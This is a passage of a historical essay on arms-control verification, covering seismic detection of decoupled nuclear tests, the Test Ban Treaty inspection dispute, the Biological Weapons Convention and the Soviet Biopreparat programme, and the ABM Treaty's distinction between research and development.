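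Nobody has shown that a five-kiloton test can achieve the full factor of 70. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of eight to ten kilotons at Azgir, in a cavity 74 metres across left by a 64-kiloton explosion. The cavity was too small for full decoupling, so the signal fell by a factor of only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the factor for a one-kiloton explosion drops to about seven at 20 cycles per second, so a seismometer close enough to pick up high-frequency waves can recover part of the hidden signal.

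To fully muffle a five-kiloton explosion in salt, a violator would need a spherical cavity about 86 metres across. The usual method is to pump in fresh water and pump out the brine. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, estimates that dissolving the salt would cost only about $600,000 and that similar construction in hard rock would cost about ten times as much. He considers both feasible. His estimate for salt excludes the cost of keeping the work secret. By the National Research Council's rule of thumb, the work would take more than two million cubic metres of fresh water, and the violator would have to dispose of the brine unobserved. The cavity would then have to stay open while empty and contain the radioactive gases from the test. The council's seismologists do not think states of concern to the United States could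 credibly hide tests of one to ten kilotons in this way.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports their caution. Project Dribble, a programme to study decoupling, planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, although it did not have to keep anything secret.

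### The Vela programme

The doubts about Penney's network led to a large research effort. In March 1959 an American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended about 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions. The panel estimated that the larger arrays would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. It also asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, up from national support of about $0.7 million.

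The government provided the money, much of it through Project Vela, which the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began in 1959. Vela paid for about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them outside the United States. Its scientists found that seismometers in deep boreholes were five to ten times more sensitive than those on the surface. They also used newer data to cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The earlier estimate had come from the records of 1932 and 1936.

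By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though Penney's network was never built. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, so a fully decoupled five-kiloton test would have been close to its limit.

### Three inspections or seven

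As seismology improved, the American government asked for fewer inspections. In 1960 and 1961 it wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. By August 1962, Vela's data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. That month the American government offered two draft treaties, a comprehensive ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. The Soviet Union rejected the first because Western inspectors might spy, and the second because it allowed underground tests.

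After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. The United States then came down to seven, and Khrushchev stayed at three. The governments also discussed putting sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet territory. The United States thought it might need as few as seven stations and the Soviet Union would accept three, which happened to be the same numbers as for inspections.

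A simple calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that one of 12 unexplained events in a year is a secret test, that inspectors choose which events to investigate at random, and that a visit always establishes whether an event was a test. Seven inspections would expose the test 58 per cent of the time, and three would expose it 25 per cent of the time. If three of the 12 events were tests, the chance of exposing at least one would be about 95 per cent with seven inspections and 62 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but might also have searched the right area and found nothing.

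Scientists could not determine which of these risks was acceptable. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* confirms that officials disagreed about the number even within the Kennedy administration. A compromise at five inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the two sides had still not agreed on how inspections would work, and Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban could have won the necessary two-thirds of the Senate.

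### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a pause in underground testing. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban, but gave up within days and returned to their 1962 draft of a partial ban. The negotiators finished the text on 25 July, and the treaty came into force in October.

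The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and no provisions for verification, so each party would rely on its own national technical means. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty did prohibit any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, so that a state could not cover a bomb with a little earth and count the test as underground.

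In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that outsiders could adequately detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans but would have difficulty detecting tests in space or in inland waters. The governments included space and inland waters in the ban anyway. The United States was willing to accept some risk of undetected cheating, but not the risk it saw underground, where a violator could work in secret and in a familiar environment.

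### Weapons research after 1963

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons design. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. At a 1973 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy gave figures for the treaty's first ten years (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1973). The United States had tested at least 249 times underground and the Soviet Union at least 77 times. American deliverable warheads had increased from 1,830 to 5,900, and Soviet ones from 210 to 2,200.

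The treaty did restrict some research. Teller opposed it partly because scientists needed explosions in the atmosphere to study the effects of weapons. The treaty also made a first test more expensive for new nuclear states. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks this helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But designers of ordinary warheads could move their work underground.

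The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests, maintained modern weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its monitoring. Kennedy accepted all four conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

A comprehensive ban would have restricted designers more, though not completely. Nitze's panel estimated that the monitoring system in the American draft would miss tests below about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock, and below 10 to 20 kilotons in loose, dry ground. The panel thought the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below those limits.

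Better seismology did not bring a comprehensive ban. In 1973 the State Department told the Senate that it supported one in principle but that some verification problems remained, including small seismic events and secret methods of testing. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about 88 times the yield of the Rainier test.

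## 1968–1992: the Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme it did not catch

The Limited Test Ban Treaty provided for no inspections, but its parties could detect most forbidden explosions from outside one another's borders. In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or other living agents to spread disease. Scientists can study and grow such agents in ordinary laboratories and fermentation plants, and the work produces no seismic waves or radio signals.

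The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war, but states could still make and store both. Diplomats usually dealt with the two together, but the British government wanted to start with biological weapons. Chemical weapons were harder to discuss while Egypt was using poison gas in Yemen and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, writes that Britain based its plan on the premise that strict verification was impossible, because inspectors would have had to monitor a wide range of dual-use work without hampering legitimate research and business. Some senior British officials had serious misgivings about a treaty based on this premise, and the American government warned Britain that it would feel obliged to attack any treaty without verification. On 6 August 1968 Britain therefore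 gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a four-page paper of ideas instead of a draft treaty.

The British paper suggested that a body of experts under the United Nations investigate complaints, in place of routine inspections. British officials had first considered the World Health Organization for this job, but the health minister replied that the organization's constitution did not allow it. He also wanted to keep arguments about Vietnam out of its conferences.

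### The research clause in the British draft

In July 1969 Fred Mulley, the British minister for disarmament, presented a full draft convention that would have banned the use, production and acquisition of biological weapons. Each party would also have promised not to conduct, assist or permit "research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents and equipment. A government could therefore have broken the treaty before making any weapons. But anyone checking compliance with that promise would have had to find out what the researchers intended.

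Mulley's complaints procedure did little to detect forbidden research or production. A state that believed it was the victim of a biological attack could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate at once. This was practical because the victim would let the investigators in. A state that suspected another of forbidden research or production had to go to the Security Council instead, with no automatic investigation, because the suspect might refuse access.

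### Nixon's renunciation

American policy changed in 1969, after the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The resulting interagency report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), noted that biological agents take time to incubate, so they were generally not considered useful on a battlefield where commanders needed quick results. A small weight of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but its effects were difficult to confine to the target.

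Officials also disagreed about how to describe the US programme. According to the minutes of a Pentagon staff meeting in August 1969, one participant said that the United States had no "biological warfare program". Another pointed out that it was producing some biological warfare agents, although not in the form of munitions. In October a National Security Council review group asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research and development, as the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records.

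On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons. He said biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His instructions to the government, in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined the American programme to defensive research and development, such as work on immunisation and safety. They still allowed research into the offensive aspects of agents that scientists had to understand to plan a defence. American laboratories could therefore continue to study how an attack would work, and a foreign government that learned of such a study would have had to trust that its purpose was defensive.

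### From two drafts to one treaty

The Soviet Union had objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would delay a ban on chemical ones indefinitely, but on 30 March 1971 it submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon approved "moving ahead promptly", according to a 1971 memorandum by Kissinger, his national security adviser. By 5 August the two governments had agreed on identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

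Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament that the final text came directly from the Soviet draft and called it "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971). The text no longer included the research clause or the direct route to the Secretary-General.

| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Work before production | Ban on research aimed at production | Ban on development |
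| Production and possession | Ban | Ban |
| Use in war | Explicit ban | No explicit ban, though the preamble gives preventing use as an aim |
| Existing stocks | Three months to destroy or convert them | Nine months to destroy or convert them |
| Complaint by the victim of an attack | Secretary-General investigates directly | Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Complaint about research, development or production | Security Council decides whether to investigate | Security Council decides whether to investigate |

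### Article I and the purpose test

In Article I, each party promises never to develop, make, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also gives up any weapon, device or delivery system designed to spread them in war or for another hostile aim.

Article I does not mention research. It bans turning a microbe into a weapon but not studying how the microbe causes disease, and the Convention does not define the point at which research becomes development.

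Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note for the United Nations, describes the Convention's rule as a test of type, quantity and purpose. Unlike a list, this test does not go out of date. The Versailles list had missed rockets, whereas Article I covers even microbes that nobody had discovered or created in 1972. The drawback is that the same microbe may be legal in one building and illegal in the next, depending on how much is held and why.

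Suppose a laboratory vaccinates guinea pigs against anthrax, exposes them to airborne spores and records how many survive. The experiment is lawful if the staff want to know how well the vaccine would protect people, but it is unlawful weapons development if they want to know how strong an attack would have to be to defeat an enemy's vaccine. A visitor would see the same animals, equipment and figures in either case.

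Other evidence might help the visitor, such as tonnes of spores, which no vaccine laboratory needs, or a bomb casing, which would be hard to explain. But these signs appear mainly in late development and production, and early work needs only small amounts. The test is therefore easier to apply to a factory than to a research laboratory.

The negotiators knew that states might use defensive work as an excuse to evade the ban. The Netherlands and Italy had suggested adding the word "protective" to Article I. According to the report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), the Geneva body that negotiated the text, the American and Soviet delegations both stated that the word did not give anyone a basis for circumventing the Convention. It only made clear that parties could develop ways to protect people against biological agents.

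### Why the Convention had no inspectors

Other treaties of the period had some means of verification. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American–Soviet missile agreements on national technical means. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had neither an inspectorate nor much they could observe from outside. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes a conference document according to which everyone understood "from the very beginning" that verification would be national, which in practice meant that each government would police itself.

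The American government accepted this partly because it saw little military value in the weapons. It had already renounced them, so the treaty required it to give up nothing more, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. This reasoning was sound for the United States but a poor guide to Soviet behaviour. An agent too slow for battlefield use could still do enormous damage to cities or farms, as the figure of hundreds of square miles in the American report implied.

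Officials also doubted that inspection could work. Harmless laboratories used the same microbes and equipment as a weapons programme would, and a state could hide a small programme in any hospital or university. In 1970 twelve countries, among them India, Mexico and Sweden, nevertheless called for a combination of national and international checks on chemical and biological weapons. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* mentions a trial in which the institute visited biological laboratories in several countries to study how to verify that they were not producing weapons agents. These laboratories had volunteered, though, which made them much easier to inspect than laboratories with something to hide.

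Another reason was that the negotiators wanted a quick agreement. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive verification, and a dispute about inspections had already helped to prevent a comprehensive test ban. If the negotiators had insisted on visits to laboratories, they might not have reached a treaty.

### Complaints to the Security Council

The Convention gave a party that suspected a violation two options. Under Article V, the party could consult the suspected state, directly or through the United Nations. Under Article VI, it could complain to the Security Council, which might open an investigation, and all parties promised to cooperate.

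Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto an investigation of itself. The permanent members included the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, the Convention's three depositaries (the governments that kept its official documents). A complaint also had to include all possible evidence, although the complaining state might need an investigation to get it.

The British draft would have had much the same weakness in a case about research. Zanders thinks Britain tried to keep the veto out by having the Council declare in advance that it was ready to consider complaints. But a permanent member could still have considered a complaint and then vetoed sending anyone to its own laboratories.

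### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the Convention. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which the American television series Frontline describes as the civilian part of the programme. Officially Biopreparat was a pharmaceutical organisation, and it did make vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes could therefore give a peaceful reason for keeping dangerous microbes, sealing their laboratories and experimenting on animals. The armed forces had their own biological institutes.

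Estimates of Biopreparat's staff at its peak in the 1980s usually range from about 30,000 to 40,000 people. Estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including the military institutes and parts of other ministries, reach 60,000 or more. The estimates differ partly in whom they count, because many employees worked on ordinary medicines and others researched dangerous diseases without knowing the purpose of their work.

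Britain and the United States complied with the Convention and, because it was in force, felt able to spend less on biological defence. This made the violation more valuable to the Soviet Union.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, American officials alleged that the bacteria had escaped from a military plant that was mass-producing them. The American government asked Moscow for an explanation but never made a formal complaint to the Security Council. Soviet officials and medical journals blamed infected livestock and tainted meat.

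In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented their account in the United States. They said 96 people had fallen ill, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with skin infections. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues who took part in the meetings thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence.

In 1986 Meselson renewed his earlier, unsuccessful requests to bring independent scientists to the city. His team worked there in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they reconstructed the outbreak even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government used to compensate families, with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists'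 notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives, friends and survivors to find out where the patients had been before they fell ill.

The team then placed 66 patients on a map. Sixty had worked or lived in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from a military biology institute called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five patients from other parts of the city had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip, where classes began on Monday 2 April.

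Weather records from the local airport dated the release to 2 April. The wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening that day, but fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of the month showed a wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Tainted meat would not explain why the victims were along the path of the wind, and the autopsies showed that the dead had inhaled the spores.

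This evidence established that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, but it did not establish a violation of the Convention. Whether the work was lawful depended on what the spores were for, and officials at the institute said they had been developing an improved vaccine, which Article I allows. Meselson and colleagues used the results of experiments on monkeys to estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, but this did not show how much the institute was producing. Scientists later reconstructed the microbe's genome from autopsy samples, in a study covered by Infection Control Today, and found no sign of genetic engineering.

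### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that the civilian network worked for the military and that its scientists were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics. He could name the institutes and say what their research was for. In 1990 the British and American governments privately confronted Soviet leaders with what they had learned.

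Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He knew about work across the whole organisation. He told Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak began when workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was running a secret programme too. They were wrong, but the purpose test made their suspicion hard to disprove because it allowed American scientists to study offensive methods for defensive reasons.

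Alibek's account also needed checking, because defectors can exaggerate. He claimed that if the wind had blown towards the city centre, hundreds of thousands of people might have died. But at a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, only 1 to 2 per cent of workers fell ill. Even if 2 per cent of the city's 1.2 million people had fallen ill and died, the toll would have been about 24,000.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak. In April 1992 he issued a decree against work that violated the Convention. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying of the outbreak that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Some Russian officials still disputed this, including the chairman of Yeltsin's own committee on biological disarmament, who said in September that he doubted the infection came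 from the military institute.

### Whether inspections would have worked

The outbreak raised the suspicion of a violation, but the defectors showed Western governments how large the programme was and what it was for. The Convention's own procedures contributed almost nothing to exposing it, and the field study at Sverdlovsk appeared two years after Yeltsin's admission.

Inspections in the 1970s and 1980s would plausibly have exposed the programme sooner. It had tens of thousands of employees and a great deal to hide. Inspectors could have compared the size of its fermenters with its output of vaccines, asked why a drug company needed certain equipment, and talked to staff. Meselson's team traced the leak to one day and one institute, even though the team arrived 13 years later and had no access to the official hospital files. Investigators who reached the city in the spring of 1979 would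 have had fresh samples and living witnesses, and could probably have disproved the story about tainted meat within weeks.

The counterargument is that inspectors would have found little they could prove. Biopreparat's managers had a peaceful explanation for most of what inspectors could see, and American scientists had found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible even in 1988. The British and American experts who visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 already had Pasechnik's information to guide them. Frontline reported that Russia had never let Western inspectors into the military facility at Sverdlovsk. In the 1990s the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, still counted verification among the problems, some of them scientific, that governments had to solve before they could control biological weapons effectively.

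Whether inspections would have helped probably depends on their type. Routine visits to civilian institutes might have made the programme slower and more expensive, but inspectors would have struggled to establish the purpose of an experiment. A right to investigate unusual outbreaks quickly would have been more useful at Sverdlovsk, but not against research that caused no accident. The Soviet Union probably would not have signed a treaty with such a right. In 1963 it had refused to accept more than three inspections a year to verify a test ban, and foreigners could not normally enter Sverdlovsk, a centre of the arms industry.

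## 1969–1978: where the ABM Treaty drew the line between research and development

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, banned development without defining where it began. But engineers have to test a missile defence in the open, where foreign satellites and listening posts can observe it, so the American negotiators could tie the ban to visible testing.

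Missile defences of that period used radars to find and track incoming warheads, and launchers to fire interceptor missiles that exploded nuclear warheads close to their targets. The Soviet Union had built a system with 64 launchers around Moscow. It took seven to nine years to build, and each of its radar and launching installations was about as big as the US Capitol, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States was building Safeguard, a system to protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana.

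Neither system was expected to provide much protection. A declassified 1970 CIA paper, described in Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), noted that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the defences. In January 1971 White House staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten American missiles against the worst Soviet threat they foresaw for 1979. But even a weak defence could prompt the other side to build more missiles and warheads to be sure of getting through. Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences would reduce this incentive.

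### The articles on development and testing

Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, which was to stop strategic (long-range) ballistic missiles, or parts of them such as warheads, in flight. It described such systems as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. Article III let each side deploy them in only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per side.

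Equipment for development and testing did not count towards these limits, but Article IV confined it to test ranges already in use or later agreed on by both sides. Each side could have no more than 15 launchers at its ranges. Without that cap, a state could have built an extra defence and called it a test range. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The main Soviet range was at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, but Soviet negotiators would not name it and said only that both sides knew where the current ranges were.

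Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. It applied the same ban to launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since these would have greatly weakened the limit of 100 launchers.

Article VI restricted equipment built for purposes other than missile defence. Neither side could give air-defence missiles or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". Each side had to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so they would be of little use for defending the interior. The Soviet Union broke this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American intelligence discovered in 1983.

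Under Article XII, each side checked the other's compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites. Neither side could interfere with the other's means, for example by attacking a satellite, or deliberately conceal anything to hinder verification. But as the State Department (1972) explained in its report to Nixon, neither had to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a state that had always assembled its equipment under a roof could continue to do so.

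The treaty therefore restricted some types of system much earlier in their development than others. The table shows the rules as the American negotiators understood them.

| Type of system | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, land-based, with interceptors, launchers and radars | Free | Allowed at agreed ranges, with at most 15 launchers | Allowed in two areas, later one |
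| Fixed, land-based, with a new technology such as lasers | Free | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned unless both sides amended the treaty |
| Sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land | Free | Banned | Banned |
| Air-defence missiles and radars | Free | Allowed, but not "in an ABM mode" | Allowed, but without the ability to counter strategic missiles |

### Defences that did not exist yet

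The second row of the table was the hardest to negotiate. In July 1971 J. Graham Parsons, a State Department member of the American delegation, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science-fiction hero, but he sympathised with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to ban new technologies. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable system. Ronald Spiers, a senior official in Washington, proposed a compromise. The treaty would ban mobile and space-based systems of any technology from the development stage onwards, but allow research and development on new fixed, land-based systems to avoid "technical and operational surprise".

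Nixon's instructions in August followed this division. He also told the delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, because the administration was interested in land-based lasers and did not want to draw attention to them. The American government had a reason unrelated to verification for leaving this work unrestricted.

The Soviet delegation at first objected to prohibiting something unknown. One of its members, Aleksander Shchukin, asked why the treaty should forbid new components that did the same job as the old ones more cheaply. In December Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested the word "currently" for Article II, so that its definition would also cover components not yet invented. Early in 1972 the two sides settled the rest in a supplement called Agreed Statement D. Under it, if either side created a defence "based on other physical principles"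 that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, they would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration used Article II and this statement to argue that Article V did not cover new technologies.

### The edge of the laboratory

The treaty did not define "development", but Smith did in a written answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee during its 1972 hearings. He wrote that the ban would start when "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working assembly of a device's parts. Earlier work, including laboratory testing, was still allowed. Smith said an important reason for this was that the early stages were difficult to verify by national technical means.

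Suppose physicists build a powerful laser to destroy warheads. They can fire it at a metal plate in their laboratory as often as they like. If they mount it in an aircraft and fire it at a target outdoors, they have begun to develop an air-based component, which Article V forbids. Firing the same laser from a fixed concrete base at White Sands is legal. Foreign intelligence agencies cannot see the laboratory experiment but have a fair chance of noticing the two outdoor tests, and they can tell an aircraft from a concrete base without knowing how the laser works.

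This boundary was much easier to check than the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had two weaknesses. First, a device counted as a component only if it could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar. The State Department told Nixon that either side could use other devices as "adjuncts", which only helped the system. A telescope in orbit might be a legal adjunct if it gave ground radars a rough warning, but an illegal component if its data were good enough to guide an interceptor. An observer could see the satellite but would find it hard to judge the quality of its data.

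The other weakness was that the Soviet Union had not formally agreed to Smith's definition. He told the Senate that exchanges with the Soviet delegation showed it understood "development" in the same way, but neither the treaty nor the agreed statements recorded this. Sidney Graybeal, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, later told senators that explanations given to Congress should not change an agreement's meaning, and that a negotiator's silence is not consent. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on mock-ups, which would have moved the boundary between research and development back inside the laboratory.

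### The SA-5 radar

Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could raise doubts about each other's compliance. It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no inspectors and could not rule against either government. One government described what it had observed through its national technical means, and the other could volunteer an explanation. The American president decided which questions the United States would raise.

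Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, considered air defence the most delicate question. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had some 4,000 air-defence radars and over 10,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, according to a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. If Soviet engineers had made 2 per cent of those launchers effective against strategic missiles, they would have doubled the 200 launchers that the treaty originally allowed.

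On 7 April 1972, before the treaty was signed, the American delegation had tried to define a test "in an ABM mode". It stated that a radar would count as tested in this mode if, for example, it took measurements of a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere, or worked alongside an ABM interceptor or radar during a test at the same range. It exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation, which means measuring how a test went. The Soviet Union did not sign this statement either.

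In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, had apparently tracked strategic missiles descending towards an ABM test range. The government did not publish how it knew, but a listener can generally detect a working radar by its radio pulses and match their timing to that of a missile test.

The observation had at least three possible explanations. The Soviet testers might have been taking precise measurements of their own missiles, which was legal, upgrading the SA-5, which was illegal, or collecting data for a new defence. A State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published with its hearing concluded that an upgrade would have needed much more testing, of a different kind, and extensive, visible changes to the rest of the system. American intelligence saw no such changes.

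The United States raised the matter at a special session in early 1975. The Soviet side denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The Americans had made the same exception in a 1972 statement, which Graybeal thought might have hurt them. The tracking stopped soon afterwards.

This was a limited success for the commission. The commission ended an activity that could have become a violation, and did so without exposing American intelligence sources. But the Soviet Union would also have stopped once it had finished its measurements, and it kept the data either way. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly violated its treaties. Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts and that he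 knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty.

The commission also settled a dispute that the Soviet refusal to name test ranges had made possible. In October 1975 a new ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet test missiles landed. The radar was legal only if Kamchatka had already been an ABM range in 1972. The Americans had left Kamchatka off the list of test ranges they gave the Soviet delegation that year, and the delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. But an older ABM radar had stood there in 1972. The Soviet side eventually acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only two ranges, so any further range would need American agreement.

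### What "ABM mode" came to mean

On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an Agreed Statement on several of the treaty's terms. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, explained how it applied to radars, and his Soviet counterpart made a matching statement. The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" would not cover radars that a state had built and used only as instruments for testing weapons. The two sides limited where such radars could stand, according to their "potential", which is the average power in watts multiplied by the area of the antenna in square metres. The limits applied to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and are especially useful for missile defence:

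- Radars with a potential above three million could stand only at ABM test ranges.
- Smaller ones that measured strategic missiles in flight could stand at those ranges or at the places where test missiles landed.
- Smaller ones that did not measure strategic missiles could stand anywhere.

A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres would reach the limit at an average power of 30 kilowatts. Analysts can estimate the area from photographs and the power from intercepted signals, so they could measure a radar against these rules. The rest of the understanding depended on purpose. If a missile just happened to pass through the field of view of a radar that was doing another job, neither side would count this as tracking. An outsider could hardly know whether the crew had recorded the missile's path, and the two sides were to address any doubt through more consultation.

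The next rule was easier to check. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), both sides promised not to launch strategic missiles towards an ABM test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment at the range was operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forced them to switch the equipment on, they had to report it within 30 days. To spot a breach, the other side needed to establish only that a launch had taken place while the equipment was operating, not why the equipment was on.

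Graybeal warned against too much precision. He thought exact figures for "ABM mode" in 1972 would have invited the other side to design around them. The two governments took that risk in 1997, when they tried to separate defences against shorter-range missiles from those the treaty limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 km per second would escape the treaty's limits if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 km per second or with ranges above 3,500 km. A state could have tested just below those figures and learned a good deal about stopping faster missiles.

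### What both sides could still learn

The treaty was strongest where a defence needed large objects or repeated outdoor tests. Analysts could count test launchers closely enough to dispute whether the Soviet Union had properly dismantled those above the limit of 15. A nationwide defence would also have needed big radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

Laboratories could work on any kind of missile defence, including those that Article V banned. In the early 1970s the US Army prepared to run simulated battles on a computer in Huntsville, Alabama, with decoys, radar clutter and the effects of nuclear explosions. The Army could use such simulations to improve missile defence software without firing an interceptor, but they could not show that a weapon would work in space. A government that wanted to rely on a space weapon would eventually have had to test it there.

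Work that the treaty allowed at the test ranges may have mattered more. After 1972 Soviet engineers developed an ABM system whose launch sites each took about six months to set up, compared with four or five years at Moscow. Laird charged that its radar was mobile and therefore illegal, but the radar stood on a substantial base that required excavation, and American officials called it "rapidly deployable" instead. Howard Stoertz, an American intelligence officer, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union wanted to deter the United States from abandoning the treaty and to be ready to deploy defences widely if either side abandoned it. Permitted development had thus cut the time needed to build a launch site to roughly six months, which was also the notice that either side had to give before withdrawing.

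## 1969–2026: limits on missile flight tests and the dispute over encrypted telemetry

Designers of long-range missiles need outdoor tests as much as designers of missile defences do. Engineers can fire a rocket motor on a stand and shake a guidance unit in a laboratory, but only a flight test takes the whole missile through launch, stage separation and re-entry at about 7 km per second. Few commanders would rely on a missile that had never completed a flight test.

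Other states can watch these flights from abroad, so negotiators tried several times to slow missile development by limiting them.

### The proposed ban on multiple-warhead tests

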